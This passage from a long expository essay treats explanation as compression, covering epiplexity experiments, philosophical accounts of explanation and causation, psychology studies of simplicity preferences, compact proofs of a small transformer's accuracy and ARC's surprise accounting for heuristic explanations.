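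One experiment used elementary cellular automata, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. A rule sets a cell's next value for each of the eight possible combinations of its own value and those of its two neighbours. Neural networks had to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Rule 15 produces simple patterns, so it gave little epiplexity and little time-bounded entropy. Rule 30's output was almost entirely unpredictable for the networks, and it also gave little epiplexity. Rule 54 produced a mixture of randomness and learnable patterns, and its epiplexity was high. Kolmogorov complexity would barely distinguish the three sources, because eight bits are enough to specify any of the rules.

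A network can also learn more than the generating program contains. In another experiment, the networks predicted the result of applying rule 30 four times to a row of 32 cells, with up to five of the initial cells hidden. The program needs only the rule and a step that deletes the hidden values, but predicting the result requires working out what those values could be. Epiplexity rose with the number of hidden cells.

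The order of the data can also affect its epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on records of chess games, with the final board position placed either before or after the moves. A short program can convert either format into the other, so K hardly changes. Putting the board first gave higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity, except at small compute budgets. After further training on 50,000 examples, the networks from the two formats solved chess puzzles about equally well, but those that had seen the board first were better at judging who was ahead. This is some evidence that the additional structure was useful, though only one pair of formats was compared and only one of the two tasks showed a benefit. Finzi and colleagues also say that high epiplexity does not guarantee good performance on any particular task.

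They also compared 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small greyscale images, with a budget of 6 × 10^18 operations. Text had the most epiplexity and images the least. More than 99% of the information in the images was random to the networks, mostly the exact brightness of individual pixels.

For larger datasets, they used published scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data. With unlimited compute, epiplexity then approaches

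S = β/(1−β) · D0^β · M^(1−β),

where M is the number of tokens, and β and D0 describe how quickly the loss falls with more data. Their values for text give about 90 billion bits for a trillion tokens, or about 3% of the total description. Images of 32 by 32 pixels give about 5 billion bits. If a learned code first replaces patches of an image with entries from a codebook, a 32 by 32 grid of such entries gives about 14 billion. Text stays ahead, but its lead shrinks from about 18 times to about 6. Part of this change reflects different data, since a trillion codebook entries cover more picture than a trillion pixel values.

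### Does naming the observer make the score less objective?

Epiplexity depends on a compute budget. K avoids this choice only by assuming an observer with unlimited computing power, and no such observer exists. A budget is also easier to justify than a preference between "green" and "grue", because anyone can check how many operations an observer can perform. Stating the budget makes it clearer whose explanation the score measures.

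The choice of network and training method is harder to defend in this way. The formal definition covers every program that runs within the limit, while the experiments mostly use transformers trained with one standard algorithm, Adam. Finzi and colleagues list this as a source of error and expect large differences between datasets to remain despite it. As in Blier and Ollivier's experiments, the lengths also leave out the training program. This matters little when the descriptions are billions of bits long, but it could change the result of a comparison between short ones.

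The format of the task can matter even when the rule stays the same. In a further experiment with rule 54, some networks predicted the row after 64 steps directly, while others also wrote out every fourth row before it. With more compute, the direct networks found more structure, and epiplexity rose. Above a certain compute budget, the networks that wrote out intermediate rows suddenly gave a shorter total description length, and epiplexity dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think these networks had learned to apply the simple rule repeatedly. Writing out fewer intermediate rows gave no such advantage, so an experimenter who tried only those formats would have missed the drop.

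Epiplexity also depends on what the observer is assumed to know already. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the measure to markets, points out that the epiplexity of simulated price movements can collapse if the learner receives the simulator's code, even though the data are the same.

The choice of programming language also remains a problem, because the length of P* depends on the machine that runs it. Suppose one model takes 1,000 bits and leaves 9,000 bits of noise, while another takes 4,000 and leaves 6,001. The first total is shorter by one bit, so the epiplexity is 1,000. If another language shortens only the longer model, by two bits, the epiplexity becomes 3,998. The best total has changed by one bit, but the structural part has changed by nearly 3,000. The invariance theorem limits how much the total can change between languages, but not how much the split between structure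 and noise can change. Sophistication is similarly sensitive, since a small change in slack can greatly change its value for a string.

A time limit can also change which explanation is best, and the best one may not describe the process that produced the data. An observer with too little compute to apply rule 54 step by step does better by describing the patterns that emerge, such as gliders, which move along the row and interact when they collide. That description is longer than the eight-bit rule that generated every row, but the observer can use it to make a prediction in time.

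## Scientific explanation as compression

Many philosophers of science think that explaining means deriving much from little. Newton's laws, for example, cover falling stones, tides and the orbits of planets, which people once treated as separate subjects. This resembles a two-part description, in which a short rule accounts for a lot of data. But few of these philosophers count bits, and what they count instead can change which explanation ranks highest.

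### Laws, patterns and what a person can rebuild

In 1974 Michael Friedman proposed counting the phenomena that science has to accept without explanation, such as basic laws. His main example was the theory that gases consist of moving molecules. Physicists once had to accept two laws as separate facts, one relating a gas's pressure to its volume and the other describing how fast gases diffuse. Both follow from the laws of mechanics if gases are made of molecules, so there are fewer facts to accept.

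This method needs a rule for what counts as one law. Otherwise someone could join the two gas laws with "and", call the result a single law and lower the count without explaining anything. Friedman offered a definition to exclude such mergers, but Philip Kitcher argued in 1976 that it failed. Counting bits avoids the problem, because two laws joined by "and" take about as many bits as the two laws stated separately.

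Kitcher's theory, which he published in 1981 and developed in 1989, counts argument patterns. A pattern is an argument with blanks and instructions for filling them. One Newtonian pattern derives a body's acceleration from its mass and the force on it, whether the body is a planet or a pendulum. The best system of explanations derives the most conclusions using the fewest patterns.

Kitcher also required patterns to be stringent, meaning that they restrict what can go in the blanks. Without this requirement, the single pattern "P, therefore P" would derive every known fact. A two-part description excludes that pattern automatically, since filling in P takes as many bits as stating the fact. It also determines how many extra conclusions would justify one more pattern, which Kitcher's theory leaves open.

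In *Understanding as Compression*, Wilkenfeld (2019) argues that one person understands something better than another, in a given context, to the extent that the first can produce more useful information about it from an accurate and shorter description. He recalls a student who memorised an entire proof in logic for an exam. The student would have been lost if he had forgotten one step, whereas an experienced logician remembers the strategy and the rules and can rebuild the rest.

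Wilkenfeld borrows the two-part form of MDL from Grünwald, but he counts only compressions that people can use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make a similar point about zip files, which are shorter than the originals but not obviously easier to understand. In logic, "and", "or" and "not" can all be defined from a single connective, the Sheffer stroke, which means "not both". Paul Humphreys objected that theories like Kitcher's imply that a logic with only this connective is better, although people find it much harder to follow. Wilkenfeld replies that such a system compresses nothing for most people, because they could only memorise it.

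This makes human psychology part of the code. Wilkenfeld hopes researchers could eventually measure degrees of understanding this way, but nobody has written down the code people use. He also says the choice of language matters little if the language is expressive and the data are rich, but much everyday understanding concerns a single event or a short argument.

### The flagpole

All these theories face an objection that philosophers first raised against an older one. In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that a scientific explanation is a sound deductive argument with a general law among its premises. Suppose a flagpole is 10 metres high and the sun is 40 degrees above the horizon. On level ground, the length of the shadow is

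shadow = height / tan(angle),

or 11.9 metres. Multiplying the shadow's length by tan(angle) gives back the height, so there is an equally good argument in the other direction. But the height of the pole explains the length of the shadow, and the length of the shadow does not explain why the pole is 10 metres high.

Counting bits does not distinguish the two arguments either. Suppose a height or a shadow takes 11 bits, enough to pick one of 2,048 lengths in centimetres, and an angle takes 10. The height and angle then take 21 bits, as do the shadow and angle, and the same formula gives the remaining length in each case.

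Kitcher replied that we should compare whole systems of patterns of argument instead of single arguments. People already explain the sizes of things by how they came into being and what has happened to them since. This pattern covers flagpoles, mountains and objects that have never cast a shadow. Adding a pattern that derives sizes from shadows would increase the number of patterns without adding any conclusions. Replacing the first pattern with it would leave out the objects that have never cast a shadow.

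The reply works for flagpoles because the two patterns cover different objects. In 1992 Eric Barnes pointed out that in other cases the two patterns cover the same objects. An astronomer can use the laws of mechanics to derive the planets' positions next year from their positions this year, or the reverse. Both patterns cover the same positions with the same laws, so Kitcher's count gives no reason to prefer the direction that explains.

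### Describing the cause first

Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, look for the direction of causation in description lengths. They measure length by Kolmogorov complexity, K. For any two strings x and y,

K(x) + K(y given x\*) = K(y) + K(x given y\*),

apart from a constant, where x\* is the shortest program for x. The total is therefore the same whichever string comes first, much as the shooting histories had the same length forwards and backwards under the same probabilities. If two objects share many bits, Janzing and Schölkopf infer only that they have a "common past", which means that one influenced the other or something else influenced both.

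A difference appears when they describe probability distributions instead of single strings. In their example, X is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and Y follows a bell curve with mean μ + λX and width σ. The causal order starts with X, which takes almost no bits, and then needs μ, λ and σ to describe how Y depends on X. The reverse order starts with Y, which follows two overlapping bell curves that already require μ, λ and σ. It must then describe how the probability that X is 1 rises with Y along an S-shaped curve. That curve is centered at μ and its steepness depends on λ/σ², so describing it repeats information from the first part. If each of these quantities takes 10 bits, the causal order takes 30 bits and the reverse takes 50.

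This comparison requires describing the two parts separately, because a sender who could refer back to the first part would not need to repeat any information it shares with the second. Janzing and Schölkopf justify this by assuming, as a first principle, that the process that sets the cause shares no information with the process that turns the cause into the effect. They also prove that the wrong order can take at most twice as many bits as the right one, again apart from a constant.

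The assumption can fail for towers and flagpoles. Wilkenfeld discusses a story by Bas van Fraassen in which a builder chose a tower's height so that its shadow would reach a certain spot. The builder had to account for the geometry of shadows, so the height and the rule for shadows share information. By Janzing and Schölkopf's reasoning, this shared information points to a further causal link, which in the story is the builder's intention.

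A single measurement of a flagpole provides no distribution to describe, so the method can't indicate the direction of causation. If the same pole is measured ten times as the sun moves, its height takes 11 bits to describe and the ten angles take 100, and the shadows follow from these 111 bits. If the shadows and angles are instead treated as the causes and described separately, they take 210 bits.

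A strange rival account remains, in which the sun's angle influences the shadow and the two together fix the pole's height. A sender using it can state the ten angles and the first shadow, from which the other shadows follow, again using 111 bits in total. But its rules for shadows and for heights must both contain the tangent formula, and must cancel so exactly that the pole stays the same height all day. The independence assumption excludes such a coincidence. Janzing and Schölkopf's equations hold only up to an additive constant, however, and repeating a fixed formula adds only a constant, so the main reason to reject the rival is the independence assumption rather than the number of bits.

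Applying the method also involves choices. Janzing and Schölkopf say that how much shared information counts as significant depends on the context, and that people should describe probabilities only to a chosen accuracy. They also make causation relative to background knowledge. For example, any two human genomes share a great deal because both are human, so evidence that two people are related has to come from what their genomes share beyond that. *Justifying additive-noise-model based causal discovery via algorithmic information theory* (2009) adds that nobody can determine a joint distribution completely, which makes the assumption of independence hard to test.

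### Which causes people count

Psychologists have tested whether people prefer simple explanations, and what they count as simple. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, measured simplicity by the number of causes in an explanation. In the first experiment, 96% of participants preferred an explanation with one cause to an explanation with two. But the one-cause explanation also had fewer unexplained causes, so participants could have been judging simplicity by all the causes or only by the unexplained ones.

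Pacer and Lombrozo (2017), in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, separated the two. They asked participants to imagine being doctors on an alien planet and choose the most satisfying explanation of a patient's two symptoms. In one version, Tritchet's disease causes both symptoms, and Hummel's disease is one of several causes of Tritchet's. In another, the symptoms require both Tritchet's and Morad's diseases, which can arise separately or because of Hummel's. Of the 68 people recruited, 36 passed the comprehension checks.

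| Explanation | Causes | Unexplained causes | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hummel's caused Tritchet's | 2 | 1 | 8 of 18 |
| Tritchet's alone | 1 | 1 | 10 of 18 |
| Hummel's caused Tritchet's and Morad's | 3 | 1 | 15 of 18 |
| Tritchet's and Morad's arose separately | 2 | 2 | 3 of 18 |

If people had counted all causes, they would have preferred the second and fourth explanations. Their choices instead fit counting only unexplained causes, which predicts a tie in the first version and a preference for Hummel's in the second. Pacer and Lombrozo connect this to Friedman's aim of reducing what science has to accept as given.

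These preferences could also follow from code lengths. Suppose each disease arises independently in one patient in 1,024, and Hummel's always causes the others. An unexplained disease then takes 10 bits to encode, and one caused by Hummel's takes none. Both explanations in the first version take about 10 bits, but in the second version the explanation with Hummel's takes 10 bits and the one without it takes 20. Participants may therefore have been judging probability, as Pacer and Lombrozo recognised.

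Their second experiment tested this by showing participants how often the diseases occurred together in 120 aliens. Of the 575 people recruited, 291 passed the checks. In the version with three diseases, participants chose Hummel's more often than the frequencies warranted, as if they had given it a prior probability of 0.69, an advantage of about 1.2 bits. In one condition, 54 aliens had Tritchet's and Morad's without Hummel's and 18 had all three, which favours the separate explanation by 1.6 bits. If people chose explanations in proportion to their frequency, 25% would have chosen Hummel's, but the fitted model implies about 56%. When the frequencies already favoured Hummel's, participants showed no significant extra preference for it. In the two-disease version, choices followed the frequencies throughout.

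People therefore seem to prefer explanations with fewer unexplained causes more strongly than the probabilities justify. Pacer and Lombrozo suggest that such explanations are an efficient way to store and communicate information for future predictions and interventions. Consistent with this, a further experiment found a stronger preference when the root cause was more strongly linked to its effects. But about half the recruits failed the checks in each of the first two experiments, so the results describe people who followed the instructions closely.

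Other studies found less consistent preferences. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* tested 544 adults with three causal structures. Participants strongly preferred simple explanations in one, modestly preferred them in another, and preferred complex explanations in the third. Improbable Research's *People’s preferences for complex explanations (new study)* (2017) describes work by Jeffrey Zemla and colleagues, who collected everyday explanations from Reddit and other websites. People tended to rate explanations as better when they also rated them as more complex, with a correlation of 0.49. This need not conflict with a two-part score, because a longer explanation may leave less unexplained.

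### Simplicity and the other virtues

How people choose explanations does not settle how they should choose them. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) address how researchers should choose explanations in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. They cite a case in which two teams gave seemingly valid but incompatible explanations of the same network, with no agreed way to decide between them. Their Explanatory Virtues Framework lists properties that they think make an explanation more likely to be true. They count an explanation as valid only if it is falsifiable and describes a causal mechanism. Among valid explanations, they give the most importance to simplicity, success on new data and being hard to vary.

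Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider a full record of a network's calculations a poor explanation because it compresses nothing, even though it is accurate, causal and falsifiable. This is why simplicity is also a criterion for a good explanation. They distinguish three measures of simplicity, which can rank explanations differently: the number of entities an explanation assumes, its description length and its Kolmogorov complexity.

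A two-part description length includes several of their virtues. Its first part measures simplicity, and its second measures accuracy, which they define as the probability of the data given the explanation. Accuracy includes what they call co-explanation, the advantage of explaining observations together. For example, if two lamps are each on half the time, describing their states separately takes 2 bits. If the explanation is that they share a switch, describing both takes only 1 bit, so the co-explanation is 1 bit.

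An explanation must also be somewhat falsifiable to give a short total description length. For example, take the claim that the seasons change when Zeus feels like it. If this makes every sequence of 12 warm or cold months equally likely, describing the sequence still takes 12 bits, and stating the claim takes more. By Grünwald's counting argument, an explanation that saves many bits must treat most possible observations as unlikely.

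The physicist David Deutsch argued that a good explanation is also hard to vary, meaning that changing its details would spoil it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an explanation E as hard to vary if no small edit increases

log P(data given E) − k(E),

where k is a measure of complexity. If k is the length of E in bits and the logarithm has base 2, this is the two-part description length with its sign reversed. The explanation with the shortest total is therefore always hard to vary in this sense.

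The formula does not fully capture Deutsch's idea, though. In a Greek myth he discusses, the world grows cold once a year because the goddess Demeter misses her daughter, who is visiting Hades. Ayonrinde and Jaburi object that other characters would do just as well. But replacing "Demeter" with an equally long name changes neither term of the formula. The formula instead penalises including any characters at all, since "it gets cold once a year" makes the same prediction in fewer bits. For temperature records from Athens alone, that bare statement also scores better than the true explanation, the tilt of the Earth's axis, which takes longer to state. Justifying the extra length requires a wider range of data, such as the reversed seasons in Australia and the height of the noon sun in different places.

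The total description length covers only the data already collected, so it does not measure success on new data. In Wilkenfeld's example of 22 data points, a quadratic curve captures the trend but misses the individual points, while a tenth-degree curve fits them more closely. Wilkenfeld accepts that someone who wanted to understand only those points would understand them better through the tenth-degree curve than through the quadratic and a list of its errors. The quadratic is better for predicting further points. A prequential code comes closer to rewarding success on new data because it scores predictions made before their outcomes were known, but it too can score them only once the outcomes have arrived.

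A bit count also doesn't measure whether an explanation describes a causal mechanism, as the flagpole example shows, unless one adds an assumption like Janzing and Schölkopf's. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest a further virtue that it leaves out: people should be able to look up one part of an explanation without unpacking the whole. This can conflict with brevity, since a heavily compressed explanation may take a lot of computation to consult.

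Keeping the virtues separate avoids these omissions but gives up a single ranking. Ayonrinde and Jaburi let researchers weigh the virtues according to their purposes, so if one explanation is simpler and another more accurate, the framework may not determine which is better. Two-part description length always ranks them, because it counts a bit of explanation the same as a bit of unexplained data.

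## Compact proofs: the length of a proof about a small transformer

People who disagree about which code to use can still agree on whether a mathematical proof is valid. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) therefore grade an explanation of a neural network by turning it into a proof about the network's accuracy. Someone who understands how a network works should be able to prove that it usually gives the right answer without running it on every input. On this view, an explanation is better if its proof is shorter or guarantees higher accuracy.

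### The task and the network

The task, max-of-k, is to output the largest of k whole numbers. In the main experiment k is 4 and each number is between 0 and 63, so there are 64^4, or 16,777,216, possible inputs. Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers on this task from different random starting points. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of all inputs.

Each network has one layer with a single attention head, a component that takes a weighted average of information from the four positions. Gross and colleagues found that the head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the integer just below it, almost regardless of which number comes last in the input. The head then copies the numbers in proportion to their weights, so the network outputs the largest one. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only one input in 7,000 consists entirely of such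 numbers.

### How a proof guarantees accuracy

Each proof has two parts. One is a program that calculates a number from a network's weights. The other is a general argument that, for any weights, this number is no higher than the network's true accuracy. Running the program on a particular network therefore gives a lower bound on its accuracy. If the explanation behind the program is wrong, the bound may be too low to be useful, but it still holds.

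A full proof includes a record of every step the program takes, and this record is much longer than the general argument. Gross and colleagues therefore measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. They measure its tightness by dividing the bound by the true accuracy.

The trivial proof takes no operations and shows that the network is at least 0% accurate. The brute-force proof runs the network on every input and gives the exact accuracy. Someone with no understanding of the network can still check some of the inputs and count the rest as wrong, so checking half of them guarantees an accuracy of about 50%. Gross told Daniel Filan (2025), in *40 - Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, that an explanation has to beat this baseline.

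### From the trivial proof to brute force

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and ran them on all 151 networks. The table shows average results for some of them, with operation counts rounded to the nearest power of two. "Cubic" and "sub-cubic" describe how fast the amount of computation grows with the size of the vocabulary, which here is 64 numbers.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
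|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | 0% | not reported |
| Sub-cubic, attention matrices never multiplied out | 2^21 | 31.6% | 2^12 |
| Sub-cubic, without the mean+diff trick | 2^21 | 34.9% | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention | 2^22 | 67.5% | 2^12 |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^14 |
| Brute force | 2^47 | 99.92% | 2^30 |

The cubic proof uses the fact that the head takes a weighted average. For the input 10, 50, 20, 30, it uses simpler inputs with the same largest and last numbers, such as 10, 50, 10, 30 and 20, 50, 20, 30. If the network gets all of these right, it must also get the original right, because a mixture of 10s and 20s cannot be worse than the worse of the two alone. There are 87,360 ways to choose a largest number, a last number and a smaller third number. For each choice, the program tries different numbers of copies of the third number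 and assumes the worst ordering.

The program also computes the network's attention scores and outputs in advance, so each case takes only a few steps. The cubic proof needs about 34 million operations, which is one four-millionth of the brute-force total and would be enough to check only four inputs by brute force.

The 100 sub-cubic strategies avoid checking every combination of three numbers. When the other numbers in an input are far enough below the largest, they get so little weight that the program can assume the worst case for their values. If another number is too close to the largest, the program counts the input as wrong. In the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, this applies to about 6.9% of inputs.

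These strategies also bound different parts of the network separately, which can make the guaranteed accuracy far too low. Suppose one part adds between −10 and 10 to a score and another part always cancels it. The sum is always 0, but adding the two separate minimums gives −20. The "mean+diff trick" moves the average effect of one part into the other before taking the minimums. It raises the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same number of operations.

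Gross and colleagues also applied the strategies to 604 networks trained on other versions of the task. With 20 numbers instead of four, the cubic proof guaranteed 88.4% accuracy on average and ran in under two minutes. A brute-force proof would take about 2^148 operations, roughly 2^70 times as many as were used to train GPT-3.

### Do shorter proofs need more understanding?

To measure how much understanding a proof uses, Gross and colleagues count its "unexplained dimensions", the numbers someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour, assuming the structure used in the proof is correct. Brute force assumes no structure, so it leaves 64 output scores for each of the 64^4 inputs, or 2^30 numbers. The cubic proof splits the network into five tables with 12,800 entries in total, or about 2^14.

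Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. Part of this correlation follows from the definitions, since a program that looks up more numbers also performs more operations.

Comparing different networks under the same kind of proof avoids this problem. Some strategies approximate the 64 by 64 table of attention scores as one column of numbers multiplied by one row. Networks for which this approximation is more accurate tended to get higher guarantees. In the strategy with the clearest trend, a measure of how well the table fits this form accounted for 41% of the variation in tightness between networks.

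There is less evidence that short proofs supply new understanding. Gross and colleagues found that replacing the last number's direct effect on the output with its average barely changed the guarantee, so this effect must be nearly the same whatever the last number is. But they concede that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights. They also could not shorten the part about copying by much, and they attribute this partly to not understanding how the weights produce copying.

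### Errors without structure

The table of attention scores is the product of four matrices, and multiplying them out is one of the steps a shorter proof has to avoid. Gross and colleagues split each matrix into a simple part, which they could handle exactly, and a remainder that looked like random noise. To guarantee anything about the network, they then had to bound the combined effect of the four remainders.

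In the network Gross and colleagues studied most closely, this effect changes the difference between two scores in the same row by less than 1.85. That is small, because increasing a number by one raises its score by about 7 on the same scale. But finding the 1.85 bound requires multiplying out the remainders. When they multiplied only some of them, the best bound they could prove was 5.67, and when they multiplied none, it was 97. A cruder method based on the overall size of each matrix gave 2,732.

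An error of 97 is as large as the score difference between two numbers about 14 apart, so the proof cannot rule out that the network gives most of its weight to a number well below the largest. Across all the networks, the average guarantee falls from 67.5% with partial multiplication to 31.6% with none.

The bounds are this loose because a proof must allow for the remainders combining in the worst possible way. In practice they mostly cancel, but there may be no short explanation of why these particular numbers do. Gross and colleagues suspect that this is common in neural networks. ARC, which funded the project, considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal. It estimates such errors instead of bounding them. For the same transformer, this gives figures much closer to the true accuracy, but without a guarantee.

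Gross was more optimistic in the interview with Filan. He suggested training networks further to suppress noise that has no function, and rearranging parts that happen not to interfere with each other so that a short argument could show this. He said he had not yet found a fundamental obstacle to larger proofs, although he expected the worst-case bounds in his next project to guarantee nothing.

### Proofs about other networks

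The max-of-k networks have no MLP layers, which most transformers use to apply a nonlinear function between attention layers. In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Chun Hei Yip and colleagues studied the MLP of a network that adds numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock. They explain the MLP as numerical integration, with each unit contributing one thin slice of the area under a curve. This explanation let them bound the error in linear time, meaning that doubling the size of the problem roughly doubles the work.

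Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that proofs can also help to choose between rival explanations. Their networks combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, and so 14,400 possible inputs. Two earlier teams had given different explanations of such networks. Wu and colleagues proposed a third, in which the network's score for a possible answer depends almost entirely on how that answer relates to the two inputs. In an idealised network that works exactly this way, the correct answer outscores the next-best answer by the same margin for every input.

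A proof based on this explanation ran three times faster than brute force, but guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for only 45% of the networks. Wu and colleagues could not get any useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. This is evidence that the new explanation is more complete, though someone else might find a better way to turn the earlier ones into proofs.

Turning an explanation into a proof by hand takes a lot of work. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to build a proof from a crosscoder, a second network trained to rewrite the first one's activations at several layers as a sum of items from a shared dictionary, called features. If ε(l) is a bound on the crosscoder's error at layer l, then

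ε(l) ≤ K(l) × ε(l−1) + the new error at layer l,

where K(l) is the most that the layer can magnify a difference. If K were 2 at every layer, an error would grow 128-fold over seven layers. For the small story-writing language models in the experiments, the bounds guarantee nothing about the whole model, though they are informative within a single MLP layer.

Much of the new error arises when several features affect the same unit, because the proof treats the strongest feature as the explanation and the others as error. Training the crosscoder with a penalty that makes one feature dominate at each unit reduces this error. After such training, keeping only the strongest feature in the middle layer preserved 63% of the performance that the full crosscoder recovered, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. A stronger penalty halved the performance that the full crosscoder recovered. Researchers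 can locate and reduce the errors, but they still can't bound them tightly across a whole language model.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead uses existing verification software on vision models to search for a circuit, a subset of the network's parts, that is guaranteed to agree with the full network throughout a continuous region of inputs. The guarantee covers that region, not accuracy on a whole task, so it does not show that compact proofs work at larger scales. The paper also formalises several notions of how small a circuit is, and someone has to choose among them.

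### What the length leaves out

Proof length also depends on the proof system. Gross and colleagues allow any system in which checking time is proportional to proof length. In some other systems, a short proof can take a long time to check, so they would count checking steps instead. The choice of system matters little when one proof is millions of times longer than another, but it could change which of two sub-cubic proofs is shorter. Even within the same system, the sub-cubic proof with simplified attention takes more operations than the ordinary sub-cubic proof and gives a weaker guarantee. But the number of operations in its attention step grows more slowly with vocabulary size, and with ten numbers and a vocabulary of 128, both proofs take about 2^24 operations.

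The length includes only the work of checking a proof, not finding it. The sub-cubic proofs use a table of how far below the largest number the others must be. The simplest way to calculate this table takes longer than the brute-force proof, but only storing and verifying it count towards the length. Someone who wanted to know the accuracy of a single network could simply run it on every input.

Someone also has to choose which statement to prove. Gross and colleagues bound the average accuracy when all inputs are equally likely. They can reweight the cases for other distributions, but if the two largest numbers were close together in most inputs, the sub-cubic proofs would guarantee very little. Their general arguments also apply to exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers, and Gross and colleagues leave this difference to future work.

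Gross argued in the interview that an explanation should compress the record of running the network on every data point, not the network's weights. The max-of-4 transformer has 8,320 weights, fewer than the 12,800 table entries in the cubic proof, so the proof does not compress the weights. It is, however, about four million times shorter than the full record of the network's operations. A crosscoder can likewise have more features than the network has dimensions and still reduce the work, because only a few features are active at a time.

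Even with all these choices settled, the method does not give a single score. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat a proof's length as a measure of simplicity and its tightness as a measure of accuracy, but length is in operations and tightness is in percentage points. The cubic proof is longer than the ordinary sub-cubic proof but gives a tighter bound, so neither is better on both measures. The proofs that no other proof beats on both measures form a frontier.

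Choosing a point on that frontier requires an exchange rate between proof length and tightness. Going from the ordinary sub-cubic proof to the cubic one takes about 1.25 million extra operations per percentage point gained, and going from the cubic proof to brute force takes about 30 trillion. Of these three proofs, the cubic one is best at any exchange rate between those two figures, but someone who needs a guarantee of 99% still has to use brute force. ARC compares proof length and tightness to the two terms in its surprise accounting, which can be added without an exchange rate because both are in bits.

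## Surprise accounting: explaining why a circuit always outputs TRUE

ARC assumes that the parts of a network are unrelated until someone points out a connection, whereas a proof must allow for the worst case. ARC then counts, in bits, how surprising the network's behaviour remains.

### Independence as a default

Mathematicians often estimate quantities they cannot calculate. Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, and nobody has proved that there are infinitely many. A random whole number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would hold with probability 1/(ln N)², which gives about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N. That number grows without limit, so the estimate suggests there are infinitely many twin primes.

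In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) call the step that multiplies the two probabilities a presumption of independence. Someone who has estimates for A and B but doesn't know how they are related should presume that they are independent, and revise the estimate if a relation turns up. This is a default, like "birds fly". For twin primes there is a relation, because any prime x above 2 is odd, so x + 2 is also odd and twice as likely to be prime. All the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%.

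The same method fails for pairs of primes that differ by 1. It predicts infinitely many of them, with probability 1, until someone notices that one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Christiano and colleagues therefore distinguish chance variation from the possibility that someone has overlooked a relation. The method's probabilities cover only the first. For example, it expects about one pair of twin primes between 10,000 and 10,100, and finding none or three would not be very surprising. The presumption of independence also depends on how a problem is written down, as Halpern and Koller's result shows.

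To make such reasoning exact, Christiano and colleagues proposed looking for a heuristic estimator, a program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. They listed six properties it should have, but knew of no estimator with all six. For example, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates, and an irrelevant argument should not change its estimate.

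*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates how a heuristic estimator should behave, using the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point in the square roots of the whole numbers from 101 to 120. With no arguments, each digit could be anything from 0 to 9 and averages 4.5, so the estimate is 90. A proof that the digit for 101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the digit for 102 is 4 brings it back to 90. Once the estimator has a proof for every digit, it returns the correct answer, 78.

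A heuristic explanation is an estimate of this kind, which assumes no structure beyond what someone has pointed out. One example is ARC's estimate of the max-of-4 transformer's accuracy, which roughly follows the reasoning of the cubic proof.

### Four explanations of one circuit

Surprise accounting scores a heuristic explanation by adding two numbers of bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

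The first number counts the coincidences that the explanation relies on. A feature of the circuit that had an even chance of being there adds one bit. The second number is log2(1/p), where p is the probability of the phenomenon given the explanation. The sum has the form of a two-part description, with the explanation as the rule.

ARC's worked example is a circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. All eight feed into both a top half and a bottom half. In each half, four gates combine the inputs in pairs, two more gates combine those results, and a seventh produces that half's output. A final gate combines the two outputs. Every gate is an AND or an OR, and a value may pass through a NOT, which swaps TRUE and FALSE, before it enters a gate. The arrangement looks random, yet the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

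With no explanation, each output is as likely to be FALSE as TRUE. Getting TRUE 256 times takes 256 bits.

The simplest explanation is that the final gate is an OR. An OR outputs FALSE only if both its inputs are FALSE, so with random inputs it outputs TRUE three quarters of the time. Each TRUE then has a surprise of log2(4/3), or about 0.415 bits, and all 256 outputs together have 106.25 bits. Specifying that the gate is an OR adds 1 bit, because it could equally have been an AND, so the total is 107.25 bits.

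The next pattern is in where the NOTs appear. Each gate input in the top half of the circuit has a counterpart in the bottom half, which makes 14 pairs, and the two inputs of the final gate make a fifteenth. In the eight pairs closest to the circuit's inputs, exactly one member of each pair has a NOT. In the other seven, either both members have one or neither does. This pattern adds 15 bits to the explanation, bringing it to 16.

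To see what the pattern achieves, write TRUE as 1 and FALSE as −1, and measure the correlation between paired values by their average product. At the first layer the paired values are always opposite, so the correlation is −1. The explanation has not yet said which gates are ANDs and which are ORs. A gate with inputs x and y that is equally likely to be either outputs (x + y)/2 on average, because two TRUEs always give TRUE, two FALSEs always give FALSE, and a mixed pair gives each result half the time. If the paired gate has inputs x′ and y′, the average product of the two outputs is the average of

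(x + y)/2 × (x′ + y′)/2.

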